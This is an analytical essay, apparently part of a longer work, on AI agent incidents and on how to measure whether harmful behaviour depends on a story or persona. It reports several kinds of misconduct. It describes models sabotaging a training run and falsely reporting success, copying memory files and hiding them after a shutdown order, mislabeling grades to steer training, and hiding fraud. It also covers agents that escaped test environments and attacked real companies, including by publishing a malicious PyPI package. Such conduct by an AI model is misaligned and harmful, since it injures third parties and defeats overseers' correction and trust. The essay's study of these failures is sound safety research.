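Anthropic discovered the tip on September 28, after 72 days. The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026) reports that the company shut down the testing process responsible and added a validation step for future tests. Anthropic told the police on October 7, met them the next day, and published an account on October 9. The police website had marked the tip as spam, so it never reached the department's Real-Time Crime Center, and the police found no sign of a breach of their systems. They nevertheless called the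 delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable". They said their safeguards had limited the effects, but that this did not make it less serious for an AI system to present an invented tip as coming from someone who knew about a killing. Unsolved cases involve grieving families and investigators who are still looking for answers.

The tip was one of several incidents described in Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). In others, Claude models used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, reached data without the required token or fee, or used link-shortening services to get around the limits of their web tool. Anthropic said the cases it had found had minimal real-world impact and were much less severe than the hacking incidents it had reported in July and September. It still turned off live internet access for all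 its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring would reliably catch such behavior.

The model was probably demonstrating how to use a web page, as its task asked, and filled the box with the kind of text that belongs there. On a restaurant's page, it might have booked a table for four. "Posing as a witness" describes what the police received, but it poorly explains what the model did. Nobody had assigned the model the part of a witness, and the witness consists of three sentences with no traits or history that would lead to a false report. If so, there is no character to remove, and the useful repair is to stop the model from submitting invented content to real organizations.

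The model might instead have believed it was in a simulation, since "example task" suggests practice, but the published account gives no statement by the model to that effect. ABC News' *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved homicide* (2026) reports that Anthropic attributed most of the behaviors in its report to "persistence", in which Claude works around a restriction when it can't complete a task as given. This explanation fits the models that got past a fee, but it fits the tip less well, because nothing had blocked the model that sent it and the instructions hadn't ruled out submitting forms.

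So the label is doubtful in one case and probably wrong in the other, but Anthropic's restrictions didn't depend on it. Cutting off the internet prevents false tips whether they come from a witness persona, a form-filling habit or a mistaken belief about the test. The reply recommends choosing first measures that work whatever the cause.

### Blame and danger

Calling something role-play sounds like an excuse, and excuses are about blame. The law on false reports shows that an action can do harm without incurring legal blame. CP24's *Anthropic AI model submits false homicide tip to police website* (2026) notes that knowingly giving the police false information is a misdemeanor in Pennsylvania, but the statute refers to "a person". It presumably doesn't cover Claude Haiku 4.5, but a detective who had spent a week on the tip would still have lost that week.

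Moral philosophers have examined this gap by asking whether you may kill an attacker who is not at fault. Judith Jarvis Thomson, in *Self-Defense* (1991), imagined a driver who is temporarily out of his mind, through no fault of his own, and is about to run you down. She argued that you may kill him if nothing else will save you, because he will otherwise violate your right not to be killed, whether or not he is to blame. Michael Otsuka disagreed in *Killing the Innocent in Self-Defense* (1994), arguing that killing someone who is not responsible for the threat he poses is as hard to justify as killing a bystander.

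Jeff McMahan, in *The Basis of Moral Liability to Defensive Killing* (2005), argued that liability to defensive force depends on responsibility for the threat, but that a small degree of responsibility can be enough. His example is a careful driver whose well-maintained car goes out of control and heads for a pedestrian. The driver has done nothing wrong, but McMahan thinks he is liable because he chose to drive, knowing that cars occasionally go out of control.

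The three disagree about when you may kill an innocent attacker, but none of them thinks the attacker's innocence makes the truck less dangerous. The hard part of their dispute mostly doesn't arise for an agent, since disconnecting Hale's email account kills nobody and the company can reconnect it tomorrow. Even Otsuka's strict view doesn't rule out disconnecting it.

McMahan's driver is more useful as a model for the operator. Rathbun's operator may have only wanted to get some bugs fixed. But the operator chose to release an agent with its own accounts and told it not to ask before replying, and so has a weak complaint if stopping the agent ruins the experiment. Otsuka's concern for bystanders applies again to large measures, such as withdrawing a whole model, which harms customers who had nothing to do with the threat.

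Courts have faced the same problem with people who act without conscious control. In *Bratty v Attorney-General for Northern Ireland*, a 1961 House of Lords decision that English courts follow, a man had strangled a young woman and said that a kind of blackness had come over him. His lawyers blamed epilepsy. The jury rejected his insanity defense and convicted him of murder, and the Lords dismissed his appeal. Lord Denning said that nobody should be punished for an involuntary act. He added that a mental disorder which has led to violence and is prone to recur is a disease of the mind, and that someone who has one should go to a hospital instead of being released.

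*R v Burgess* (1991) applied this reasoning to sleepwalking. Burgess hit a sleeping neighbor with a bottle and a video recorder, apparently while asleep himself. The jury found him not guilty by reason of insanity, which cleared him of blame but meant detention in a secure hospital. The Court of Appeal upheld the verdict, although the judges thought the evidence showed that he was unlikely to be seriously violent again. The court treated a danger of recurrence as an additional reason to call a condition a disease of the mind, but didn't require one.

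English law distinguishes a disorder that arises inside a person from the effect of something outside, such as a blow to the head, and a person affected by an outside cause can go free. This distinction is a poor guide to danger. In *R v Quick* (1973), the court quashed the conviction of a diabetic nurse who had attacked a patient, because insulin, an external cause, had lowered his blood sugar. In *R v Hennessy* (1989), another diabetic's blood sugar had risen because he had not taken his insulin, and the court classed that cause as internal. Either man could have had another episode the next time he mismanaged his diabetes. A defender of the lesser response will compare Hale's instructions to the blow to the head. They are external to the model, but they load again at the start of every session.

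#### Where software differs from a sleepwalker

Detention is a serious imposition on Burgess, so courts need strong grounds for it. A pause causes an agent's users some delay and can be undone within minutes, so a much weaker suspicion is enough to justify it. The law must also detain Burgess entirely or leave him free, whereas a company can take away Hale's email account and still let him write practice dialogues.

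Restraint is less effective against an agent that can be copied. Detaining Burgess protected people from him because there was only one of him. Slashdot's *Hit Piece-Writing AI Deleted. But Is This a Warning About AI-Generated Harassment?* (2026) reports that Rathbun's operator deleted the virtual machine and the server on which the agent ran. This ended Rathbun, but anyone could still use the models behind it and the text of its personality file, which Shambaugh had published in full. Shambaugh had complained that society's usual ways of correcting bad conduct don't work on such an agent because it is ephemeral, editable and endlessly duplicable. It can escape a ruined reputation, for example, by starting again under another name.

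On the other hand, copying makes the danger easier to measure. The judges in Burgess's case had to rely on doctors' opinions on the chance of another attack, because they could not put him back in the same situation a thousand times, with and without the bottle. Investigators can do almost exactly that with an agent if someone has saved it. Shambaugh asked for the history of Rathbun's personality file, which might have shown whether the operator or the agent wrote the combative lines. Pausing the machine would have protected other maintainers just as well as deleting it, and would have preserved whatever evidence it held.

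Still, blame and danger are related, because intent helps predict what someone will do next. A driver who swerved at you on purpose will probably turn around and try again, while one who had a seizure will not. A persona could likewise help predict how an agent will behave once somebody changes its instructions, and using it this way doesn't excuse anyone.

### From this harm to the next one

Suppose two companies discover that their agents have sent a supplier the same threat. Deleting Hale's instructions would stop the threats at one company, but the other company's agent would threaten suppliers under any instructions. Both companies should cut off the email account, tell the supplier that the threat was false, and look for other recipients. The reply is enough to establish this without any theory of personas, so it would hold even if the theory in *The Persona Selection Model* turned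 out to be wrong.

By the afternoon, the first company may have found a fault in a single file, while the second has found one that may affect every customer of the model and should warn the developer that rewriting a prompt won't help. The reply rests on what the two incidents have in common, so neither company can use it to work out which kind of fault it has found. They also can't use it to predict how bad the next incident would be. A spam filter caught the Philadelphia tip, so the harm that tip did is a poor guide to what a more plausible tip, or one sent to a department with a worse filter, might do.

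Shambaugh wrote that whether malicious people or poorly supervised agents are behind such attacks is "a distinction with little difference". That is true for the person under attack, but less true for the next thousand people, whom he was also worried about. If operators direct the attacks, the number of attacks depends on how many people want to harass somebody, and tracing the operators would deter some of them. If a personality file as tame as Rathbun's can lead to an attack that nobody wanted, the number depends on how many people run such agents with good intentions, and most of them would not be deterred because they don't know their agents could attack anyone.

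## Whether the harm stops when the story is taken away

Neither company has to guess which kind of fault it has. It can connect its agent to a mailbox that delivers nothing, run it on the same supplier many times with the story in the prompt and many times without, and count the threats. Frame-dependence is then the difference between the two rates, with all else kept the same:

frame-dependence = rate of harmful actions with the frame − rate without it

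Suppose the course company's agent threatens the supplier in 40% of runs as Hale and in 4% without him. Removing Hale then prevents nine threats in ten, so the company has good reason to repair the prompt and leave its other agents on the same model running. It still shouldn't reconnect the email account, because an agent that writes to 400 suppliers would threaten about 16 of them even without Hale. If the rates are instead 40% and 30%, removing Hale only reduces the number of threatened suppliers from about 160 to 120. The company should then keep the model away from real email in any role and warn the developer, since other customers' agents may behave the same way.

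The remaining rate matters as much as the size of the drop. A fall from 95% to 59% is also 36 points, but it isn't reassuring because the rate is still above half. Small samples can also mislead. With 20 runs of each kind, rates of 40% and 30% mean eight threats and six, a difference that chance could easily produce. Reliably telling those rates apart takes about 350 runs of each kind.

### From blackmail to newer failures

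Anthropic's blackmail scenario, the experiment that made this question prominent, is now mainly of historical interest. In its first version, according to Fortune (2025), Claude Opus 4 learned from a fictional company's email that another system was about to replace it and that the engineer responsible was having an affair. *Agentic Misalignment*, published in June 2025, reported blackmail rates of 96% for both Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, 80% for both GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta, and 79% for DeepSeek-R1, according to a second Fortune article (2025).

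These rates were measured with the frame in place, so they don't show how much the behavior depends on it. The study came closer to testing that when it separated runs in which the model said the situation was real from runs in which it said it was in a test. *I must delete the evidence* (2026) cites *Agentic Misalignment* and one other study for the finding that models behave well when they think they are in a test and worse when they think the situation is real. This counts against the simplest defense of role-play, that the model blackmails because it knows the scene is fiction. But nobody assigned the two beliefs at random. A detail that made one run seem real might also have made blackmail seem more useful, and a model that suspects a test may behave well only because it expects to be graded.

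Later Claude models stopped blackmailing in this scenario, and heise's *Anthropic finds answer* reports that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has received full marks on the evaluation. But Anthropic's safety document for Haiku 4.5, which Willison quotes, withheld the full results because the model had often recognized the scenarios as tests. Anthropic did not trust the model's behavior in those tests to show what it would do in a real emergency.

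Sonnet 4.5 is a similar case. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports that its blackmail rate fell to near zero after training on invented scenarios much like the test. In situations very different from that training, it still misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5.

In their summer 2026 follow-up, Lynch and colleagues looked for harmful behavior in new stories and found four kinds. Some agents secretly sabotaged their operator's work, and some helped a user conceal fraud. Models that graded other models gave false grades to influence future training. One agent, Claude Opus 4.5 under the name Atlas, coached an employee to pass confidential information to people outside the company.

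In the sabotage scenario, Gemini 3.1 Pro worked as a research agent on a project to remove a model's internal representations of introspection. After objecting that this would take away the model's ability to withdraw consent, it replaced the data for the procedure with zeros, so the training run changed nothing, and then reported that the run had completed successfully. Gemini interfered in 19 of 20 runs and hid it in 11. Most of the eleven other models sometimes interfered openly, but only Kimi K2.6 hid its interference, in one run.

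In the fraud scenario, a founder who was closing his company asked the agent to tidy up records of a $35,000 payment to himself. DeepSeek V4 tampered with the records in all 20 runs, GPT-5.5 in 13, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in none. In another run, GPT-5.5 instead used the founder's laptop to warn the investors after he had told it to stop.

The newer failures don't fit well with the idea that a model is continuing a story about a villainous computer, though such a model might well blackmail an engineer to survive. In three of the four kinds, the models mostly acted for reasons that many people would respect, such as protecting another model or exposing a false safety claim. They behaved like the conscientious Assistant that developers had tried to create, except that they deceived or bypassed the people they worked for. In the fraud cases, the model often just did what a user asked.

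The details of a story still affect the rates. The script for the Atlas scenario barred the other characters from suggesting a leak. Opus 4.5 disclosed information to outsiders more often in earlier versions, where a human intermediary was more active. In the final version, it never did so itself in 20 runs. Maury Shenk, who runs the alignment company Ordinary Wisdom, said in The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *‘This is AI out of control’* (2026) that "you can definitely set up these scenarios so that they have a particular outcome". Lynch pointed out that nobody had instructed the agent to leak or to coach anyone. Both are right, which suggests that testers should treat the other characters in a scenario as part of the frame and vary them too.

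Gemini's concealment also recurred in different stories. As a cybersecurity agent, it deployed unauthorized procedures and forged a manager's approval. In a scenario modeled on MJ Rathbun, it copied its memory files to a public blog after its operator told it to shut down. When the operator made it remove them, it created a secret copy. We would expect concealment to recur across employers, tasks and characters if it were a tendency of the model. But Lynch and colleagues adjusted their scenarios to find such failures, so the examples don't show how often Gemini would do this in a story chosen at random.

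### Removing a character and removing a motive

In the follow-up's grading experiment, models read records of sessions in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 had refused an instruction, for example to help maintain a surveillance system, and labeled whether it had complied with its operator. The correct label was always "non-compliant". The two versions of the prompt differed in one sentence. The standard version warned that developers would use sessions labeled "non-compliant" to train such conduct out of future models. Claude Mythos Preview gave the wrong label in 85.6% of calls with the warning and 27.8% without it. By the formula, that is a frame-dependence of 57.8 points, and an engineer might conclude that the prompt was at fault.

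A third version makes that conclusion hard to defend. Its prompt warned that developers would train against sessions labeled "compliant", so a false label would harm the refusals and a true one would protect them. Mythos Preview's error rate fell to 16.7%, and Claude Opus 4.8's fell from 74.4% in the standard version to 3.3%. The warning told the models what their labels would do, without giving them a character to play. The same aim, protecting the refusals, explains both the false labels and the true ones, so the lower error rates don't show that the models had given up that aim.

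The aim also carried over to a longer task. When Claude Opus 4.6 conducted a whole simulated audit and labeled the other model's behavior at the end, it gave the wrong label in all ten runs of the standard version and in no run of the reversed version. However, Lynch and colleagues had chosen sessions about causes that Claude models tend to care about, and GPT-5.5 mislabeled only 11.1% of the standard calls. The prompt without the warning still described a training pipeline, so the 27.8% rate was measured with some framing in place.

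If the harm stops when the character or story is removed, this is therefore evidence of role-play only when the agent's reasons for acting are still in place. An agent with a lasting goal would also stop if the harm no longer achieved anything.

Kutasov and colleagues came closer to changing the character alone. They gave Claude Sonnet 4 a scenario about sabotaging cancer research and varied only the AI's name. The model misbehaved much more often under randomly chosen names than under the name Claude. The researchers think that under another name, the model moves away from its safety-trained character and continues the prompt as a drama, perhaps one it learned from science fiction. But it still misbehaved quite often under its own name, so the name explains only part of the behavior.

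*The Shadow Self* (Chen, Su and colleagues, 2026) tested agents in generated scenarios with most of the drama removed. There was no malicious request or faulty software, but an ordinary task happened to offer a risky shortcut. In one scenario, an assistant at an overwhelmed hospital could speed up its work by sending patient records to an outside service. Across 21 models, agents took the risky action in 20.9% of scenarios on average. The rate was 0.3% where the risky action was blackmail, compared with 37.0% for deception and 41.5% for disclosing sensitive data. The comparison with the 2025 rates is rough because the models and scenarios differ, but it suggests that agents leak data even without the special plot that blackmail needs.

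Chen and colleagues then varied the framing for one model, GPT-4.1, across 400 scenarios. It took the risky action in 20% of them with no framing, 21.25% when the prompt described the setting as real, and 18.75% when the prompt described it as a fictional test. The researchers call this a meaningful influence, but the difference between real and fictional is ten scenarios in 400, which could well be chance.

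Personality made a larger difference. The rate was 25.75% with a risk-tolerant persona and 17.00% with a risk-averse one. Taking away the risk-tolerant persona would remove 5.75 points, or a little over a fifth of the risky actions, which is close to the second version of Hale's case. At the other extreme, Lu and colleagues assigned harmful roles to models that complied with very few of the same requests without a role. An openly evil character can account for nearly all of the harm, but operators who want useful agents will mostly write mild characters, and a mildly reckless one may account for little of it.

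Questioning GPT-4.1 would not have revealed how often it took risky actions. When the researchers described the action and asked whether it was ethical, the model approved in only 3.25% of cases, but it took such actions itself in 20% of scenarios.

### How a story affects the choice between a goal and a harm

Jaipersaud and Creager (2026), in *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals*, separated the story in tests such as the blackmail scenario from the decision inside it. In these tests, a model can keep an assigned goal only by doing harm. They paired 14 goals with 18 harms to make 252 such conflicts, and presented them in forms ranging from a few lines with two options to a simulated mailbox. They tested only Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an older and fairly small open model, so the exact figures may not carry over to current agents.

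In the shortest form, the model answers with one letter, and the researchers read its preference from the probabilities it gives the two letters. They express the preference as a margin *d*, where

probability of choosing the harm = 1 / (1 + e^(−d))

A margin of 0 means even odds, and a positive margin means the model favors the harm. In separate questions, the model had compared the goals by how bad it would be to lose them and the harms by how severe they were. These comparisons gave each goal and each harm a score, and the sum of the two scores explained about 56% of the variation in margins for conflicts the researchers had held back. The goal scores alone explained 23% and the harm scores alone 30%. The model moved toward harm when the goal was more important and toward refusal when the harm was more severe, with little sign that the effect of one depended on the other.

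The researchers then wrote 94 of the conflicts into short fictional scenarios. The line that best fitted the change was

d with the story = −7.53 + 1.10 × d without it

In a conflict with a margin of 5 in the short form, the model chooses the harm about 99% of the time. On this line, the story lowers the margin to about −2 and the probability of harm to about 12%. A conflict that starts at 10 ends at about 3.5, where the model still chooses the harm about 97% of the time. The story made the model more cautious by a roughly constant amount and largely preserved the order of the conflicts from least to most risky.

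The engineer's argument depends on the story causing the harm. In this experiment, removing the story would have made harm more likely, so the frame-dependence was negative. The preserved order also suggests that the model was making much the same trade-off with and without the story. However, the researchers had assigned every goal in the prompt, so the model could have weighed those goals consistently without having a goal that nobody assigned.

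In the same scenarios, the model also chose the harmful action more often when it had to call a software tool (73.8% of responses) than when it described its next step in a sentence (47.8%). A company that tested Hale in a chat window could therefore underestimate what he would do with an email account.

The mailbox versions moved the rate the other way. When the messages were open and the prompt stated that only the harmful action would save the goal, the model took it in 45.3% of runs. The rate was 25.4% when the model had to work this out, and 2.8% when it also had to find the relevant messages. Jaipersaud and Creager split each rate into two parts:

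rate of harm = share of runs that reach a decision × share of those decisions that are harmful

In the last version, 84% of runs never reached either the harmful action or a refusal. Of the runs that did, between a sixth and a fifth ended in harm. The 2.8% harm rate is low mostly because the agent rarely got far enough to choose, rather than because it showed restraint. A more capable agent would presumably find the messages more often, so its harm rate could rise even if its preferences stayed the same.

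In another test, the researchers inserted one of the two letters as if the model had already chosen it, then asked the model to act. The model took the harmful action about 98% of the time after the harmful letter and about 3% of the time after the letter for refusal. If a session already contains Hale's decision to threaten someone, the model may likewise continue with the threat even after an engineer edits Hale's description, so a fair comparison should start from a fresh session.

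### Whether the model takes the story to be true

If a role changes only what a model writes, little of its effect should remain once the role is taken away. Sturgeon and colleagues tested something close to this with their truth probes. They trained each probe on the model's internal activity at the end of 800 true and 800 false statements. Because a role might shift the scores of all statements at once, they compared falsehoods that people of the character's time believed with falsehoods on the same topics that those people would have rejected. They used 15 characters, with 120 statements of each kind per character.

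The roles had a selective effect, because the falsehoods of the period kept higher scores than the matched falsehoods. But the period falsehoods still fell well short of counting as true. In Llama 3.3 70B, after fine-tuning on in-character answers, they averaged 0.43 on the scale from false to true, compared with 0.86 for true statements that people of the period accepted.

The researchers also had the models assert a period belief and then replied, "Are you sure? Many experts disagree." The fine-tuned models often withdrew the claim but kept speaking as the character. The internal scores weakly predicted which claims the models would defend. They defended about 7% of claims scoring one standard deviation below average and 27% of claims scoring one above.

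On Llama, the broadly malicious models, which were trained on bad medical advice, reasoned from their false claims in 82% of follow-up questions, compared with 34.5% for the fine-tuned characters. Nobody had assigned these models a historical role, so an engineer had no role description to delete.

The deeper character training also had effects beyond acting out the character. The resulting Llama models denied modern facts 37.5 percentage points more often than the original model. But the researchers left the character's description in the prompt during these tests, so the results don't show how much of the increase would have remained without it.

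Sturgeon and colleagues acknowledge that their probes may measure how coherent or likely a statement is rather than whether the model believes it. Incident investigators can best use a probe to decide where to look. If the model's internal picture of the world has hardly changed, fixing the prompt is worth trying first. A large change is a reason to test the model in many other situations before trusting that fix.

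### Why a measured difference can mislead

Removing a frame usually removes other things too. Hale's prompt contains his ruthless character, but also an instruction to get a signed contract by Friday. If the company deletes the whole prompt, the agent may stop making threats because it no longer has any reason to write to the supplier. Testing the parts separately might give these invented results:

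| What the prompt contains | Runs with a threat |
|---|---|
| Hale and the Friday deadline | 40% |
| A courteous executive and the Friday deadline | 30% |
| Hale without a deadline | 8% |
| Neither a character nor a deadline | 4% |

Removing the deadline but keeping Hale lowers the rate by 32 points, while replacing him with a courteous executive lowers it by only 10. A company that compared only the first and last rows would find a difference of 36 points and blame Hale. It would then rewrite the character and leave the deadline, the main cause, in place, where it could affect the next agent with a sales target.

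Another problem with laboratory tests is that the version without the story is usually still fiction. The company, the messages and the victims are invented, and models often notice. *Evaluation Awareness*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, cites tests in which Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time but disclosed this in only 2.3% of interactions. Lynch and colleagues sensibly chose their main examples from sessions in which the model expressed no such suspicion, but at those rates this method would miss most of the suspicion. Asking the model directly doesn't solve the problem either. *I must delete the evidence* reports that when models were asked whether the scenario was an evaluation, some took the question itself as a sign that it was.

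It isn't clear whether models that suspect a test are more or less likely to act harmfully. Gemini 3.1 Pro hid its sabotage in 7 of the 12 runs in which it mentioned that it might be in a test, and in 4 of the 8 in which it didn't. In *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models* (2025), the open model QwQ carried out 69.7% of harmful tasks that were plainly hypothetical and 36.2% of realistic ones, the opposite of the pattern in the blackmail study. But one of the hypothetical tasks was to forge a transcript for "Test University University", and agreeing to this doesn't show that a model would harm a real person.

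Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested* reports that Anthropic tried to reduce the model's suspicion by suppressing internal features linked to fake or suspicious content, and that misbehavior then increased in some cases. Lynch and colleagues report that this kind of suppression raised Sonnet 4.5's rate in the original blackmail scenario from 0% to about 7%. The model's suspicion may therefore have kept some of the harm from appearing in tests.

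In *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models*, suppressing test awareness raised another model's compliance with realistic harmful tasks from 20.1% to 41.8%, but strengthening that awareness also raised compliance. Some of the increase may therefore come from disturbing the model rather than from changing what it believes about the test.

A record of a real incident gives an investigator a better starting point, because at least the original events were not staged. The investigator can resample, which means rerunning the model from a chosen point in the recorded session, and change the character, the deadline or one sentence about the setting while keeping the rest. Researchers have done this with the real break-ins of 2026, where the sentence about the setting told the model that its targets were simulated.

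## When the model says it thought it was a simulation

Anthropic looked for those break-ins because OpenAI disclosed on July 21, 2026, that several of its models had escaped an isolated test environment and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own cybersecurity test runs and found three incidents. It found a fourth in August, while collecting records for an outside investigator. A wider search of about 481 million records found no others of similar severity.

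### The four incidents

All four happened in capture-the-flag exercises built by the same outside partner, Irregular. In these exercises, a model receives a fictional scenario and has to break into another machine to retrieve a piece of secret information, the "flag". The prompt wrongly ruled out internet access, which a misconfiguration had left open, and set no other limits on where the model could look for the flag. The models worked alone for roughly 10 to 34 hours per run, without the filters that block hacking in Anthropic's released products.

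In January 2026, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its own target unreachable. It tried to end the exercise, but another configuration error kept the command from working. It tried to give up seven more times during the session. Between attempts, it searched for other machines, took control of one belonging to an uninvolved third party, and read one person's private information there.

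The other incidents date from April or later. Claude Opus 4.7 had a fictional target whose name nearly matched a real company's. After failing to find the flag for most of the session, the model came across the real company's web application, downloaded user records and deleted an account. The same company was attacked in three other runs of the exercise.

Claude Mythos 5 tried to reach its fictional target by publishing a malicious package on PyPI, a public registry of Python software, under a name that the fictional company's staff would install. Getting an account took more than a thousand actions, as the model looked for a phone number and money to pay for one. PyPI removed the package within an hour, but 15 outside systems had already installed it. Anthropic believes all of them belonged to security firms that scan new software. One of them exposed its login details, which the model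 used to enter that firm's live database.

The fourth model was an internal research model about as capable as Mythos 5. Its target went offline after 24 hours, as the exercise's settings required. The model searched for it, decided it was inside a replica of the entire internet, and scanned roughly 9,000 possible targets. It broke into one company's systems, later recognized that the company was real, and stopped.

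In its July 30 report, Anthropic said the three incidents it then knew of were "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". A harness is the software that surrounds a model and connects it to its tools. Anthropic thought the models' belief that real systems were simulations was arguably reasonable. It was also cautiously encouraged that the newest of the three models had stopped without prompting.

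On September 9, after experimenting on the recorded sessions, Anthropic withdrew its strong claims about what the models had believed. It now found that the models had reasoned with bias and had also been reckless, meaning they were willing to take harmful actions in the narrow pursuit of a task.

The simulation explanation also applies to fewer of the incidents than the July report suggested. The early version of Opus 4.6 never described its surroundings as simulated, although 87% of its reasoning passages treated the machines it attacked as part of the exercise. Opus 4.7 wrote plainly that its target was a real website. Only Mythos 5 and the internal research model maintained that the internet was fake.

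### Mistake, indifference and rationalization

Suppose the course company wrongly tells its agent that every address is a dummy. The agent then threatens the supplier, and the agent's written reasoning includes the remark "dummy address, so no harm done". That remark could mean three things.

The remark could reflect an *honest mistake*, in which case the agent weighed what it knew fairly but reached the wrong answer, and it should stop once the supplier writes back with details that no fake supplier would have. It could also be a sign of *indifference*, if the agent would send the threat whether or not the supplier existed. Or it could be a *rationalization*, if the supplier's existence matters to the agent but it reads the evidence in whatever way allows it to continue.

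Two tests help to tell these apart. An investigator can show the same evidence to a fresh copy of the model that has no task to finish. If the copy reads the evidence very differently, something in the session has biased the agent's reading. The investigator can also resample the session with stronger or weaker signs that the supplier is real. If the agent's statements change but its conduct doesn't, the stated belief wasn't controlling the conduct.

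Both tests compare what the model wrote and did under different conditions, so neither requires a theory of what it means for a language model to believe something. Anthropic's researchers sometimes disagreed on that question. The results can be mixed, since an agent may begin with a mistake and later defend it because it has already acted on it.

### Claude Mythos 5

Mythos 5 plausibly made an honest mistake. The prompt had ruled out internet access, and hacking exercises often include realistic details. The systems' calendars showed a date in 2026, which the model took as proof that they were staged, presumably because its training data ended earlier. Early in the session, it wrote that publishing the package on the real internet would be a real attack and "NOT okay", then concluded that it was probably in a simulation.

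Anthropic tested this by showing fresh copies of Mythos 5 the outputs from the session one at a time, without the context. The copies judged 79% of the outputs to be signs of a real system. During the session, the model had clearly made that judgment in only three cases, or 1% of its actions. In 72% it described the output as part of the simulation, and in 27% it didn't address the question.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to the model in the session. The fresh copies had to answer a direct question, and they hadn't seen the prompt that ruled out internet access. Anyone who trusts such a prompt should be somewhat less convinced by a realistic web page.

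But that discount should shrink as the evidence accumulates. Suppose the agent starts with odds of 99 to 1 in favor of a simulation, and each new observation is twice as likely on the real internet as in a simulated one. Each observation then halves the odds:

odds of a simulation after n observations = 99 / 2ⁿ

After seven observations the odds are 99 to 128, so the real internet is already more likely. The session contained almost 1,900 actions. Many of the observations were related, because a very thorough replica would produce them all together, so a careful reasoner would update more slowly than this formula implies, but should still update toward the real internet.

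Mythos 5 moved the other way. Researchers paused the recorded session at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Shortly after it committed to publishing the package, it acknowledged that they might in about 88% of its answers, but by action 250 the figure was about 15%. The figure fell to almost zero after the first compaction, in which the software replaces the earlier part of a long session with a summary, and was still near zero when the model published its package. It rose to about 40% after the second compaction. The wording of each summary probably affected the answers, which is another reason to doubt that they followed the evidence.

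Mythos 5 gave inconsistent answers when questioned further. When the researchers asked for the probability that the target was real, it answered 5%. When they asked why it was going ahead anyway, it called the 5% a lazy hedge and lowered it to 1 or 2%. Among all the cases in which it had admitted some chance of harm, it went back to claiming certainty in 56% when questioned this way, and stopped or scaled back in 7%. Even a 5% chance that the target was real was a good reason to check, but the model never systematically tested whether its internet was real.

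The model's answers also depended on who it was told would read them. It acknowledged possible harm in 13% of ordinary answers, but in 27% when the researchers described the question as a private note that operators wouldn't see. The effect is not large, but an honest estimate of the danger shouldn't change with the audience.

#### Changing the evidence

The fresh copies show that the model's reading was biased, but not whether its conduct depended on that reading. To test this, the researchers returned to action 67, just before Mythos 5 committed to its plan, and edited the preceding output to include signs of a real or a simulated system, such as certificate information. With signs of a real system, the share of runs in which the model wrote that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it went on to act against outside systems stayed near 45%. At an earlier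 point, when it was still exploring, it went on to act against them in 74% to 89% of runs, whichever signs it saw. In one run, it wrote that it was "proceeding regardless" after noting that the package index looked real, or else was a very complete simulation.

Weakening the simulation story changed what the model wrote but made almost no difference to what it did, which looks like indifference. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar finding from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which investigated a separate incident in one of its own tests. In simulated replications, the model gave invalid reasons for regarding people as simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. Models from other providers gave similar results, although the problems were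 most prominent in Mythos 5.

However, pure indifference doesn't fit another of Anthropic's results. When the researchers added one line identifying the host as live on the public internet and not a replica, Mythos 5 never published the package by its original route. In 22% of runs it looked for a simulated place to publish instead, which would be pointless for an agent that didn't distinguish real targets from simulated ones. The distinction affected the model only when the evidence left no room for another reading. As long as some doubt remained, the model used it to continue, which is closer to rationalization than to indifference.

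The line may also have worked because the model took it as a warning from the organizers that the host was off limits, since real servers don't normally carry a notice that they aren't replicas. A separate experiment makes this plausible. Researchers inserted a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope, without mentioning whether anything was real. When the reminder was the latest message, Mythos 5 stopped at once in 90% of runs. When three turns of its own activity followed the reminder, it stopped in only 40%. Some of its conduct came from a tendency to continue what it was already doing, which its beliefs about the internet, true or false, would not explain.

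Anthropic also looked for hidden doubts using a tool that turns the model's internal activity into written descriptions. For 44 of the 234 actions in which the model called its environment simulated, the description indicated that the environment was real. But the tool sometimes invents things, and Anthropic treats the result as weak evidence. Anthropic found no sign that the model was explicitly aware of misleading anyone, so calling the excuse a lie would overstate the evidence.

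The excuse also changed between runs. Anthropic later built simulated exercises that had no solution inside the permitted systems. In 76% of the runs where Mythos 5 did something severely harmful, it treated the whole environment as fake. In the other 24%, it accepted that the infrastructure was real but decided that the people it met were bots or actors. It never took such an action while writing that both were real. The exercises were in fact simulated, so its doubts were correct. Still, if an agent can drop one part of its excuse and act on the other, correcting one fact at a time probably won't stop it.

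### The internal research model

Unlike Mythos 5, the internal research model tried to find out whether it was in a simulation. It ran experiments and produced about 50,000 tokens (words or parts of words) of reasoning on the question. The evidence was mixed. Security certificates matched the genuine ones, but a well-known public storage site was missing and some replies came back implausibly fast.

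Its reading was still biased. In the session it treated 31% of the evidence as pointing to the real internet, while a fresh copy judged 66% of the same evidence that way. When the researchers replayed the deliberation, the model concluded in 75% of replays that it was in a simulation, so the original conclusion wasn't a rare slip. The contrast with Mythos 5's 1% comes partly from the choice of period, because Anthropic examined this model while it was deliberating and Mythos 5 hardly deliberated.

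The July report had highlighted the moment when this model recognized a real company and stopped. Resampling from that moment gives a much less comforting picture, because the model backed off within ten actions in only 5.5% of reruns. If every further stretch of ten actions carried the same independent chance, the model would have even odds of stopping after about 120 actions:

chance of having stopped after n stretches = 1 − 0.945ⁿ

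But the chances may not be independent. Once a run has produced a reason to ignore the company's name, it may keep using that reason and might never stop. Anthropic doesn't know which description is closer to the truth.

The model's behavior depended on what it believed was real. It never backed off when the researchers replaced the company's name with a fictitious one. When they began its reasoning with a statement that the target was real, it backed off every time. It never backed off when they began with a statement that the internet was simulated, and it backed off 14% of the time with a neutral opening.

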